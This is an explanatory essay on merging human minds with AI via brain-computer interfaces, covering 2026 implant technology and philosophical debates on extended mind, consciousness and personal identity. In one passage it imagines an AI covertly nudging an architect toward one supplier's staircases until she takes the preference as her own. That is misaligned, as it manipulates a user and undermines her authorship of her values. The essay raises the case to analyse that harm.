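# Merging Human Minds with AI: Extended or Distorted Consciousness, and the Conditions for Reversing It

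## What a merger of a human mind with AI would be, and what exists today

A merger of a human mind with artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed two-way link between a person's brain and an AI system, close enough that the two jointly produce thoughts, memories or decisions. The link would run through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records or alters brain activity, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. Nobody has built such a merger. A few companies name something like it as a long-term goal, and philosophers disagree about whether it would enlarge a person's mind, damage or replace it, or only provide a faster tool.

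Suppose an architect named Marta has an implant that reaches large parts of her brain. While drawing a stairwell, she begins to wonder whether it is wide enough for the fire code. Before she puts the question into words, the implant sends her brain activity to an AI, which infers what she wants to know and looks up the rule. The implant then stimulates her brain, and the required width comes to her as though she had remembered it from her training. She doesn't hear it spoken or see it on a screen. She cannot tell this memory from the ones she acquired herself unless the designers have added a marker.

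### The idea of "the merge"

Ray Kurzweil, the AI scientist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, has long predicted that technology will let people go beyond the limits of their biological brains. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. He regards the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and he told an audience at the company's headquarters that "ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain". Subsense has so far experimented on mice, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

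Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to become one. In 2019 he talked of putting the technology into a human brain as early as 2020, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant*, but the first operation on a person did not take place until January 2024.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has used the word more loosely. In *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017, he argued that the merge had already begun, because phones, social media feeds and search engines steer what people do, feel and think. He wrote that it might go on to involve electrodes, or that people might just become "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought a merge was probably humanity's best case once superhuman AI arrives, which makes it a safety proposal as well as a forecast. He has since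 described something much closer to Marta's situation: according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, he would not put an implant in his own head but dreams of a technology that would let him think something and have ChatGPT answer.

Altman's loose sense of merging includes anyone with a phone, so it is a poor guide to what happens to a mind. Journalists use the word loosely too. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first Neuralink user, Noland Arbaugh, Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's electrodes sit in his motor cortex, the region that directs movement, and let him move a cursor.

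### How a BCI reads, decodes and writes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode right beside a neuron can pick up its individual spikes. Electrodes on the surface of the brain average over thousands of neurons, and sensors outside the skull average over millions, so sensors farther from the neurons record less detail. Reading means recording this activity and decoding it to work out what the person intends, perceives or is trying to say.

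Intended movement is the easiest thing to decode. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest when a person means to move in one particular direction, and more slowly the further the intention turns away from it. During calibration the person watches targets on a screen and tries to move towards them while the device counts spikes on every channel. Software then finds the weights that best convert the counts into movement. In the simplest version the estimated velocity of the cursor is

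v(t) = b + w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + wₙrₙ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is the number of spikes on channel i in the last fraction of a second, wᵢ is a pair of weights (one horizontal, one vertical) and b is a constant. Present-day decoders use neural networks in place of the weighted sum, but they do the same job. Recording conditions shift from day to day, so the weights go stale and the user has to recalibrate. The user changes as well. Neuralink's participants begin by trying to move a hand, and within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and simply want the cursor somewhere, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French fan magazine's digest of the company's announcements. Researchers call this mutual adjustment of brain and decoder co-adaptation.

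Speech decoders work similarly, but they use attempted movements of the mouth and throat instead of the hand. They usually include a language model, which selects the most likely sentence among those consistent with the signals. Some of the text on the screen therefore comes from the statistics of language rather than from the speaker's brain.

Writing is the reverse process, in which the device changes neural activity, for instance by passing a current through an electrode. Medicine already does this in coarse ways. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to produce hearing, and deep brain stimulation eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease. These treatments fall well short of writing a particular thought, and so does BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) uses to illustrate the state of brain-to-brain links. Two "Senders" could see a Tetris-like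 game and decided whether a block should rotate, and sensors on the scalp picked up the decision. A "Receiver" who could not see the game got the yes-or-no answer through magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain, which either produced a flash of light or did not. The Receiver knew beforehand what a flash would mean and worked out the answer from that, so the thought "rotate the block" was never itself written into the Receiver's brain.

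To do what the opening case requires, engineers would need to know which pattern of activity in Marta's brain amounts to remembering one particular number. A movement decoder needs only activity that correlates with direction, and it can learn from thousands of trials in which a target on a screen shows the correct direction. No comparable set of labelled examples exists for memories, and the pattern that works for one person may not work for another. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts involve areas all over the brain. Aleph is developing a rival method, so it has a reason to stress this limit, but the gap is so large that the exact figure matters little. An electrode's current also activates whatever cells and fibres are nearby, regardless of their function.

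Mistakes would also be harder to correct in a merger. When a decoder misreads an intended movement today, the user sees the cursor go astray and steers it back. If a wrong stair width came to Marta as a memory, she would have nothing to show her that it was wrong.

### What exists in late 2026

Implanted BCIs are still rare. Will Biederman, the founder of a company that wants to avoid surgery, estimates that about one hundred people have received one (Constantin, *The pieces are finally in place*, 2026). Neuralink would account for roughly a third of them. The company counted 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 in an announcement of 25 November. These are its own counts, but a hospital has confirmed the seven participants in the British study (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*).

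The November announcement was about a pivotal trial, which is designed to supply the main evidence for an application to sell the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the trial, and Neuralink is recruiting people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. The trial will measure how well participants control digital devices and whether the system stays safe and reliable over time, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The company has not said how many people will take part or for how long. The implant is still investigational and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

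Neuralink specifies 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads for its implant, but fewer have worked in practice. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, 10 to 15% of the electrodes were functioning in Arbaugh, some of whose threads pulled back from the brain, and 39% were functioning in the second participant. Neuralink made changes after the trouble with Arbaugh's threads, before operating on the second participant, and says the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh.

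Performance has come a long way even so. Researchers usually score cursor control on a grid of N squares, by the formula

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record, which the company published in October 2026, is 11.32 bits per second, or slightly more than one net correct selection per second on such a grid. The company says an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second. A good implant user can therefore point about as well as someone with a working hand, which is a large gain for a paralysed person. This measure of pointing does not show how much of a thought gets through. Paradromics, a competitor, claims in *Think Fast* that its Connexus implant exceeds 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company itself introduced.

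Other groups have decoded language. Two people with paralysis used an academic implant to type by attempting finger movements, and the faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Zohny and Savulescu cite speech implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute. Synchron places its electrodes inside blood vessels, so the patient doesn't need open brain surgery. Some brain-reading systems need no implant. Meta trained one on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours while a magnetoencephalography device recorded the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

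Almost all of this work decodes attempted or real movement. Another of Zohny and Savulescu's examples comes closest to reading a half-formed thought. This decoder needed an MRI scanner and a language model to reconstruct stories that people were hearing or imagining.

The return half of Marta's link, from computer to brain, does not yet exist. In 2021 Neuralink's engineers described a chip that could both stimulate and record through 1,024 electrodes, but the implant in current users only sends data from the brain to the computer, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an explainer on the fan site ElonX. Neuralink plans to send data to the brain with a visual implant called Blindsight. In 2024 the FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. A 2026 copy of Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a human trial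 as "upcoming" and reports an implant in a blind cat. Even if Blindsight works, it would let users see only points of light or crude shapes, which is far simpler than giving them a remembered fact.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million and the most explicit plan for a merger. Its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), and OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes the company's blog on its plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", send and receive information by ultrasound, and keep implants out of brain tissue. These are still aims, and the founders think of the effort "in decades rather than years",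 according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

Ultrasound can detect brain activity indirectly, because more blood flows to neurons when they fire. Sound waves that scatter off red blood cells can map this flow across much of the brain, which would ease the coverage problem. But the blood responds seconds after the neurons do, so the method is slow, and the good results so far come from people or animals with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 Aleph published an image of a living human brain taken through the intact skull. It shows the blood vessels in detail but does not decode thoughts. Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, was enrolling volunteers for its first human study of through-skull reading in October.

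### Degrees of merger

A merger can be shallow or deep, and Zohny and Savulescu offer a set of factors for grading its depth. They wrote about two human minds joined by technology and explicitly excluded AI, so applying their factors to a person and an AI is an extrapolation.

Zohny and Savulescu's scale runs from "connected companions", an ordinary couple who text and call, through a "harmonized pair", who share some thoughts and feelings directly but remain two people, to a "singular duo", whose two psychologies have become one. A couple's position depends on how much thinking and experience they share, how much information passes between them, how long and how stably the link lasts, how much control each keeps, and how far each needs the other's brain to recall a memory or have an experience. The speed of a merger matters separately, because it can affect whether each person's earlier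 psychological identity survives. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish psychological connectedness, the direct links between a person's memories, intentions and character at two times, from continuity, an overlapping chain of such links. A slow merger can preserve both, but a sudden one may break the direct links while keeping the chain, which they count as a kind of death of the earlier identity.

The table applies the factors to a regular chatbot user, a present-day implant user and Marta. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

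| Factor | Chatbot user | Implant user, 2026 | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cognition | Can be extensive, but in turns | Slight: the AI converts intended movement into commands | A single act of remembering runs through both |
| Shared experience | None known | None known | Open: the answer enters her experience, the search may not |
| Bandwidth | Typing and reading speed | About that of a mouse, outward only | High in both directions |
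| Speed of onset | Gradual | One operation, then practice | Depends on how the designers phase it in |
| Duration and stability | Minutes or hours at a time | Many hours a day; decoders drift | Continuous |
| Voluntary control | High: close the window | High in use; removal takes surgery | Low, unless she can see and refuse suggestions |
| Interdependence | Varies with habit | High for using a computer, low for thinking | High: some memories need both |

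Whether someone has a brain implant is a poor guide to how far their mind has merged with AI. Arbaugh has electrodes among his neurons, yet the AI he uses does little more than a mouse driver. Someone without an implant who talks through every major decision with a chatbot may share far more of their thinking with a machine. Marta differs from both because information comes back into her brain without passing through her senses, where she could notice and weigh it.

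One of Zohny and Savulescu's factors is whether the two partners are aware of the content they share and identify themselves as parts of a merged mind. This factor is hard to apply to a merger with AI because it assumes that both partners have experiences, and nobody knows whether an AI system does. For Marta, it covers only whether she knows which of her thoughts pass through the AI and whether she counts them as hers.

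### Consciousness, extension, distortion and reversal

Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, as distinct from the information a person can use or report. A camera with suitable software can sort bricks by colour as well as Marta can. When she looks at a red brick, there is also something it is like for her to see the red.

Extension means that the person remains and their mind or experience comes to include processes in the AI. Marta's cognition has extended if the AI's search for the fire code counts as part of her remembering, in the way that some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. Her consciousness has extended only if some of her experience takes place partly in the AI, which could be false even if her cognition has extended.

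Distortion means that the link damages or ends the person's experience, identity or authorship of their thoughts. Suppose the AI nudges Marta towards one supplier's staircases, and after a year she sincerely describes the preference as her own taste. Her authorship of that preference has been damaged, even if every fact the AI supplied was correct. It is also possible that the link neither extends nor distorts her consciousness, and that she is only using the AI as a hidden reference book.

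Reversibility is the return towards baseline after disconnection. Baseline means the person's measured abilities, brain activity, values and self-description before the link. Reversibility has to be judged separately for the device, the abilities, the brain and the person, because success with one does not guarantee success with the others. The device is reversible if a surgeon can remove the implant without leaving threads behind. Marta's abilities have returned if, without the AI, she recalls building rules as well as she did before the operation. Her brain would have returned to baseline if its activity during recall again resembled the recordings from before the link.

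The person is the hardest layer because it concerns what someone values and who they think they are. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease whose tremor improves under deep brain stimulation while her personality and interests change. Her doctors propose an adjustment that might undo the change, but she refuses because she likes her new self.

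## The case that a merger would extend consciousness

The case for extension began with Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), who used examples of a notebook and a computer game in *The extended mind* to argue that a person's thinking and beliefs can include things outside the skull. They did not claim this for experience, and both later gave reasons to think that consciousness stays in the head. Others think those reasons fail. Much of the dispute concerns the fact that a person can use a notebook only through the eyes and hands, which an implant like Marta's would bypass.

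### The extended mind thesis

In Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers imagine one player who rotates each shape in her head to see whether it will fit, and another who can press a button to rotate it on the screen. A third player, in the future, has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is clearly as much a part of thinking as mental rotation is. The button does the same job as the implant, but outside the head. Anyone who cites the skull as a reason to treat the two differently is assuming the point in dispute.

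Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, not just to move it into position.

Clark and Chalmers draw from this what philosophers now call the parity principle: if part of the world does a job that we would readily count as part of a person's thinking if it happened in her head, then that part of the world is part of her thinking. In his 2008 wording, which Wheeler quotes, Clark adds that this is true "for that time", so an outside process could join a mind and later leave it.

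Clark and Chalmers use another example to extend their argument from thinking to believing. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook entry guides his actions just as Inga's stored memory guides hers. On their view, if he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would now believe something different even if his brain were exactly the same.

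Clark and Chalmers name four features of the notebook that make it count as Otto's memory. It is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily. He trusts it automatically when he reads it. Each entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure that this past endorsement is necessary, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Whether it is necessary matters a good deal for Marta, who may never have read the rule that her implant supplies.

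Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource outside the head can be part of the mind as long as it is generally there when the person needs it. This is their answer to the objection that a notebook can get lost, so the real mind consists only of what a person carries everywhere in her head. Inga also loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk. They extend the argument to implants. If people could one day plug in a module for extra short-term memory, the processes involving it would be as cognitive as if the module had always been there.

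Generative AI fits the notebook model less neatly because it produces sentences its user has never endorsed. Clark still expects the idea to apply. In an interview that Stephen Downes excerpts, he says that outside information counts as part of someone's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that we will soon "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate concept for activities such as writing and drawing with generative AI, and discusses risks including creative atrophy and alienation.

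### Causing and constituting

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse causing a mental state with being part of it. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, explains the objection with their example of blood circulation, which keeps the brain thinking but isn't itself a kind of thinking. Similarly, Otto's notebook might cause him to form a belief without being part of that belief.

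Clark accepts the distinction and denies that he has overlooked it. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), he points out that a television picture depends closely on the incoming signal, but this does not make the transmitter part of the machinery that produces the picture. The argument about Otto is that the notebook and the brain together control his behaviour as a stored belief would. Chalmers replies similarly in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* (2019) that the argument depends on the parity principle and that a close causal connection was never supposed to be enough.

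Adams and Aizawa also argue that something can be part of a mind only if it has meaning of its own, as they think thoughts do. Words in a notebook fail this test because they get their meaning from the people who use them. Chalmers answers that the contents of biological memory also get their meaning from something else, their relations to conscious states. Vold adds that Otto could rely on his partner's memory instead of a notebook, and a partner's brain would pass the test. The test is harder to apply to an AI model, since its internal states are not words that somebody wrote down for a reader.

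Much of this disagreement disappears for an implant. Clark describes a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage. Doctors connect an external silicon circuit to her brain, and she can divide as before. According to Chalmers, Adams and Aizawa accept that her thinking would extend into the circuit. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* likewise treats the mere possibility of cognition outside the skull as a familiar consequence of many theories of mind. The controversial claim is that people already extend their minds with notebooks and similar tools.

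Chalmers therefore proposes limiting the extended mind thesis to what a person reaches through perception and action, as Otto does when he reads and writes in his notebook. He thinks brain-computer interfaces are closer to Diva's circuit. So even critics who deny that Otto's mind extends into his notebook could accept that Marta's thinking extends into a computer.

### From extended cognition to extended consciousness

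None of this shows that experience extends. Inga is not conscious of most of her beliefs at any given moment, and Clark and Chalmers used this fact to defend their thesis, writing that the mind can extend even if consciousness does not. Extended consciousness is also a claim about where the processes that produce an experience are located, not what the experience is about. A toothache seems to be in the tooth, but the activity that produces the feeling could be entirely in the brain.

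Vold thinks that anyone who accepts the argument about Otto should accept a parallel argument about experience:

1. What makes an object part of a conscious mental state is the role it plays.
2. An object outside the body can play the same role as something that is certainly part of an ordinary conscious state, such as a piece of the brain.
3. So an object outside the body can be part of a conscious mental state.

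The first premise is the important addition. It applies to experience what Clark and Chalmers had said about belief. To support the second, Vold imagines a patient whose failing neurons could be replaced one by one with silicon chips that do the same work. Suppose the surgeons find it safer to put the chips in a device worn around the ear, which Vold calls an iCog, and wire it to her healthy neurons. If chips inside the skull would have preserved the patient's experience, it is hard to see why moving them a few centimetres should make a difference. Vold adds that the device could be made of living neurons, so an opponent could not attribute a loss of experience to the silicon.

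The iCog is a good reply to anyone who thinks the skull matters in itself, but it gives much less support to the first premise. Anything that plays the role of a belief is plausibly a belief, but many philosophers doubt that experience is just a matter of playing the right role. Chalmers calls this view of consciousness implausible in a passage that Vold quotes. Theories of consciousness also differ on this point, since global workspace theory explains consciousness by what a system does with information, and integrated information theory explains it by the system's physical causal structure.

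In *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein make a different argument for extended consciousness, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. In their version, a person keeps these predictions accurate by acting on the world, so the brain's model cannot be separated from the person's surroundings.

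Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's extra premise is that what makes up an experience is spread over time. In *Attuning to the World* (2020), they say that arguments for keeping consciousness in the head usually ask what makes up an experience at a single instant. Their blog post *5. Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness* gives the example of culture shock, where they treat the longer history behind the experience as part of what constitutes it, along with its immediate causes. If they are right, an AI that had adapted to Marta's brain for years, while her brain adapted to it, could be part of what makes up her experience.

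This premise may count too much as part of consciousness. A school may shape how a woman sees the world for the rest of her life, but few people would call the school part of her consciousness. In *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023) respond to several challenges from Facchin and Negro and conclude that the argument withstands them all.

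Clark had already answered a related argument, which the philosopher Alva Noë based on experiments with blind people. The participants wore a camera whose images were converted into touch on the back or, in later versions, the tongue. The feeling of touch eventually gave way to something like vision, and they would duck when somebody threw a ball at their heads. This happened only after they had learned how moving the camera affected what they felt. Noë concluded that experience depends on the whole loop of movement and sensation, not on the brain alone. Clark replied that the loop may only have trained the brain, and that the brain's own activity may have been enough to produce the experience afterwards.

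The same reply applies to Marta. Years of co-adaptation could change what her experiences are like while leaving all the mechanisms that produce them in her head. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein would say that this separates an experience too sharply from its history. But anyone who wants to know what happens when Marta switches the AI off needs some such distinction, because switching it off stops its signals without changing her history with it.

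### Why consciousness might stay in the head

Clark's positive case for locating consciousness in the brain is based on timing. On some theories, the brain combines information into a single experience by making separate groups of neurons fire together with millisecond precision. Muscles and limbs are heavy and slow, so they filter out fast signals, much as a wall blocks the treble from next door but lets the bass through. Signals from the body and the world can therefore drive the brain, but they cannot take part in the fast exchanges that produce experience. Clark concludes only that if theories of this kind are right, the best argument for extended consciousness fails. He also rejects the familiar shortcut of appealing to a brain kept alive in a vat, because a vat that supplied everything the body and world normally do might be part of the machinery of consciousness.

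Vold has several objections. Computers can already carry out more operations per second than a brain. Vision also brings in information very quickly, and the brain slows it down. The parts of a watch move at different speeds and still work together, so an outside component might only have to do its job at the right moment. Vold also asks why speed, if it did matter, would matter only for conscious processes, since an experienced driver makes rapid adjustments without being aware of them.

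The point about vision persuaded Chalmers, who had himself suggested that consciousness needs a high-bandwidth connection. The watch example is less convincing. Clark's claim concerns a process in which neurons have to fire together within milliseconds, and a component that acts too late does not do its job in that process. The driver example shows that some unconscious processing is fast, but Otto's address can stay in a notebook for weeks before he needs it.

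In his 2019 paper, Chalmers appeals to directness instead of bandwidth. He thinks information is conscious only if it is directly available for controlling reasoning and action. An address in Otto's notebook has to pass through his eyes and visual cortex before it reaches the parts of his brain that control what he does. Information already in the right part of the brain needs only the last of these steps. The notebook can still hold a belief, because a stored belief has to become conscious before it guides a decision anyway, and reading is one way for that to happen. An experience has no such preliminary step. So Otto's beliefs can extend into his notebook, but his consciousness does not.

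Vold replies that natural eyesight gives no more direct access to the world than a pair of glasses does. She imagines internally identical twins with poor eyesight, one of whom is wearing glasses and sees clearly while the other sees a blur. The example is weak because the twins' brains begin to differ as soon as light passing through the glasses forms a different image in the eye. Chalmers also points out that he is comparing information in the world with information already in the brain, not two ways of seeing the world.

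Chalmers does not consider his argument decisive. A defender of extended consciousness could deny that experience needs direct availability, or could find direct availability in some process outside the head. Chalmers offers the argument mainly to explain why nobody has found a convincing example of extended consciousness that relies on perception and action.

Neither argument rules out extending consciousness through a direct neural link. Clark says in a note that his conclusion holds only for "standard human agents circa 2009", and that a fast, high-bandwidth interface between brain and machine might expand the physical basis of consciousness. Chalmers goes further, saying that examples of extended consciousness are easy to find once circuits like Diva's are allowed. Engineers would only have to move the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that go with experience, into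 a circuit outside the head.

Both concessions depend on what the link does. With a cochlear implant, the experience of hearing still depends on how the brain processes the signals. A link that read the brain by tracking blood flow with ultrasound would be far too slow on Clark's account. To extend consciousness, the outside circuit would have to take over some of the brain's work in producing an experience, and do it fast enough. Nobody has built such a circuit, so extended consciousness remains a thought experiment for now.

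### Three cases

The table applies these conditions to a phone assistant, an implant that only reads the brain, and an implant like Marta's. The answers are judgements based on the arguments above, and those in the last row follow Clark and Chalmers.

| Condition | Phone assistant | Read-only implant | Two-way implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Usually, given power and a network | While it is switched on and calibrated | Yes |
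| Easy access | Yes, by typing or speaking | Yes | Yes, before she has even put the question into words |
| Automatic trust | Varies; a careful user checks | Hardly applies to a cursor | Yes, unless a marker warns her |
| Past endorsement | For her own notes | Does not apply | Only for facts she once learned |
| Return route that bypasses the senses | No | No | Yes |
| Does cognition extend? | Sometimes | In some uses | Yes, though not every fact becomes her belief |
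| Does consciousness extend? | No | No | Probably not, unless the link is much tighter |

**A phone assistant.** Suppose Marta, before her operation, keeps all her building notes in a phone assistant and uses it every day. If she relies on the notes as Otto relies on his notebook, they count as part of her memory. The answers the assistant generates do not, because she has never endorsed them and ought to check them. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably fail their conditions for most people, but that files on a person's own computer might pass. An exchange with the assistant could still be part of her thinking, as pressing the Tetris button is.

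The assistant is also less reliably available than it seems. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend themselves with generative AI become vulnerable if the service is cut off, for instance by a power failure. Even if it were always available, everything the assistant produces reaches Marta through her eyes and ears, so on Chalmers's argument her consciousness does not extend. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein might disagree if she had used the assistant for long enough.

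Like Neuralink's device, NEO, a Chinese implant for people with paralysis, is read-only. Trial participants used it to control robotic limbs. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports that China approved NEO for clinical use in March 2026, the first approval of its kind for an invasive brain-computer interface.

Otto's conditions hardly apply to such a device, since it holds no information for the user to believe. The parity principle does apply, but it gives little reason to count the device as part of the user's thinking, because nerves and muscles do a similar job when they carry out an intended movement in a healthy body, and we don't usually call that thinking. Cognition extends if the user moves a Tetris shape to find out whether it fits, but it would also extend if she did this with a mouse. A speech decoder whose language model helps to choose the user's words comes closer to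 being part of her thinking.

Zhao and Lin draw on the extended mind thesis to argue that a long-used implant can become part of a person's system for acting in the world, and that removing it may be more than taking away a tool. This claim is about agency and dependence, and it gives no reason to think that experience extends. The signals leave the brain directly, but the user learns the result by looking at a screen or a robotic arm. Some users say that a device feels like part of them, but the brain could produce that feeling by itself.

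**A two-way implant whose output arrives like memory.** Marta's implant meets the first three conditions better than Otto's notebook does. It is always there, she doesn't have to look anything up, and she trusts what it supplies because it feels like her own memory. If she once learned the stair width and the AI now stores it for her, the case for counting it as one of her beliefs is very strong.

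The case is less clear for a rule Marta never learned. If constant availability, easy access and automatic trust are enough for belief, she already believes everything in every building code the AI can search, including rules she has never heard of. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, but then the rule becomes her belief only when the AI supplies it. The search itself can still be part of her thinking, by analogy with Diva's circuit. The analogy is imperfect because Diva's circuit restores something her own neurons used to do, whereas no part of Marta's brain ever searched a database. Adams and Aizawa could therefore accept that the circuit is part of Diva's thinking and still resist the same claim about Marta's search.

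When an AI finds an answer and an implant then stimulates a person's brain so that she has the experience of remembering it, her consciousness probably does not extend to the AI. The experience begins only after the stimulation, and she would presumably have had the same one if some other machine had stimulated her brain in exactly the same way. The AI's search is like the unconscious work that her own brain does when a name comes back to her after a few seconds. She doesn't experience that work, although it is part of her thinking.

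A tighter link could change the answer. Suppose a stroke destroys a small area of Marta's visual cortex, and an outside circuit takes over its work. When she pictures the stairwell, the circuit exchanges signals with the rest of her brain every few milliseconds for as long as the image lasts. Neither Clark's argument from timing nor Chalmers's argument from directness would then count against extended consciousness. The circuit would not need any experiences of its own, just as a single neuron does not. Whether her experience extended into the circuit would depend on Vold's first premise, that playing the right role is enough. If it did extend, switching off the circuit while she pictured the stairs would remove part of the experience itself, much as the stroke had.

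## The case that a merger would distort or replace the person

A circuit that took over part of Marta's visual cortex could extend her experience only if circuits can support experience. If they can't, the operation would leave a gap where part of her experience used to be. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes about AI and the mind, thinks this is one of two ways people who merge with AI could unknowingly end their own lives. Her argument is strong against replacing brain tissue but much weaker against adding a device to a healthy brain. The main danger of an added device is that Marta may no longer be able to tell which thoughts and values are her own.

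### Four kinds of distortion

Distortion covers four harms, and a merger could cause any one of them without the others.

Marta's experience could fade or stop even if her memories and values stayed the same. If a circuit replaced her visual cortex, she might still describe and draw a stairwell accurately without any conscious experience of seeing it.

The original person could cease to exist even though somebody conscious remains. If a company copied Marta's brain into a computer and destroyed the original, the copy might not be Marta, even if it remembered her childhood, shared her tastes and enjoyed its life.

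Marta could survive the merger with values that are not her own, such as a preference for one supplier's staircases that the AI gave her. She could also mistake the AI's output for her own thought, even if the output is correct and fits all her values. For example, she seems to remember a stair width from her training, but it came from the AI.

Some of these harms are easier to detect than others. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, expect patients to report changes if an artificial part fails to support the experience that the old tissue did. But a conscious copy would probably believe that it was the original, and a person whose values had drifted would sincerely hold her new ones, so asking them would not settle whether the merger had replaced or distorted the person.

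### Schneider's argument

In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider argues that if microchips cannot support consciousness, anyone who replaced the brain areas responsible for it with chips would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like the earlier person but experiences nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, the conscious person who wakes up from the operation "may not even be you" if there have been too many changes.

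Schneider thinks experiments could show whether digital hardware can be conscious. She is less hopeful about personal identity, because philosophers have argued about it for centuries and no experiment seems able to decide between their theories.

Many people who hope to merge with AI believe that a person is a pattern, like software, that could run on a brain or a computer. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern lasts even though the water molecules change all the time.

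Schneider answers with the story of Jake Sullivan, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy the organisation of his brain into an android. The scan succeeds, but Jake is still in his old body, with the tumour. He and the android have the same pattern, yet they are two people, so having Jake's pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake. A defender of the pattern theory could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the original Jake meets this condition, so the revised theory correctly implies that the android is not Jake. But it also implies that a customer does not survive as the android, so the company can no longer promise immortality.

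The story is a good objection to copying, but Marta's link doesn't copy her. Even replacing her neurons one by one would keep her on a continuous path, as Coseru (2024) acknowledges in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*. Schneider's point would apply if the AI learned so much about Marta that it could write and decide just as she does. A company might offer that model to her family after her death, but it would only resemble her.

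Turner and Schneider also object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause events. This objection is less convincing, because someone who holds the software view can say that a person is a program running on a particular machine, and a running program does exist in time and cause events.

### Adding a device to an intact brain

Schneider's most vivid examples involve replacement. Turner and Schneider imagine a shop called the Center for Mind Design, which sells a package called "Merge" that augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider uses the term "brain drain" for what happens if the mind depends on a working brain and someone replaces so much of her brain with chips that she dies. Schneider also advises great care in adding "even a single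 brain chip", but the danger she has just described comes from replacing brain tissue with chips.

Suppose instead that all the neurons behind Marta's experience stay in place and keep working. Even if chips cannot be conscious, adding one beside those neurons does not take her experience away. Surgery or badly aimed stimulation could still injure her. Ordinary use of the device could also deprive her of some experiences. If answers always arrive before she starts looking for them, she will rarely struggle to remember something. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation similarly lose the experience of working out a route, but nobody thinks they are ceasing to be conscious.

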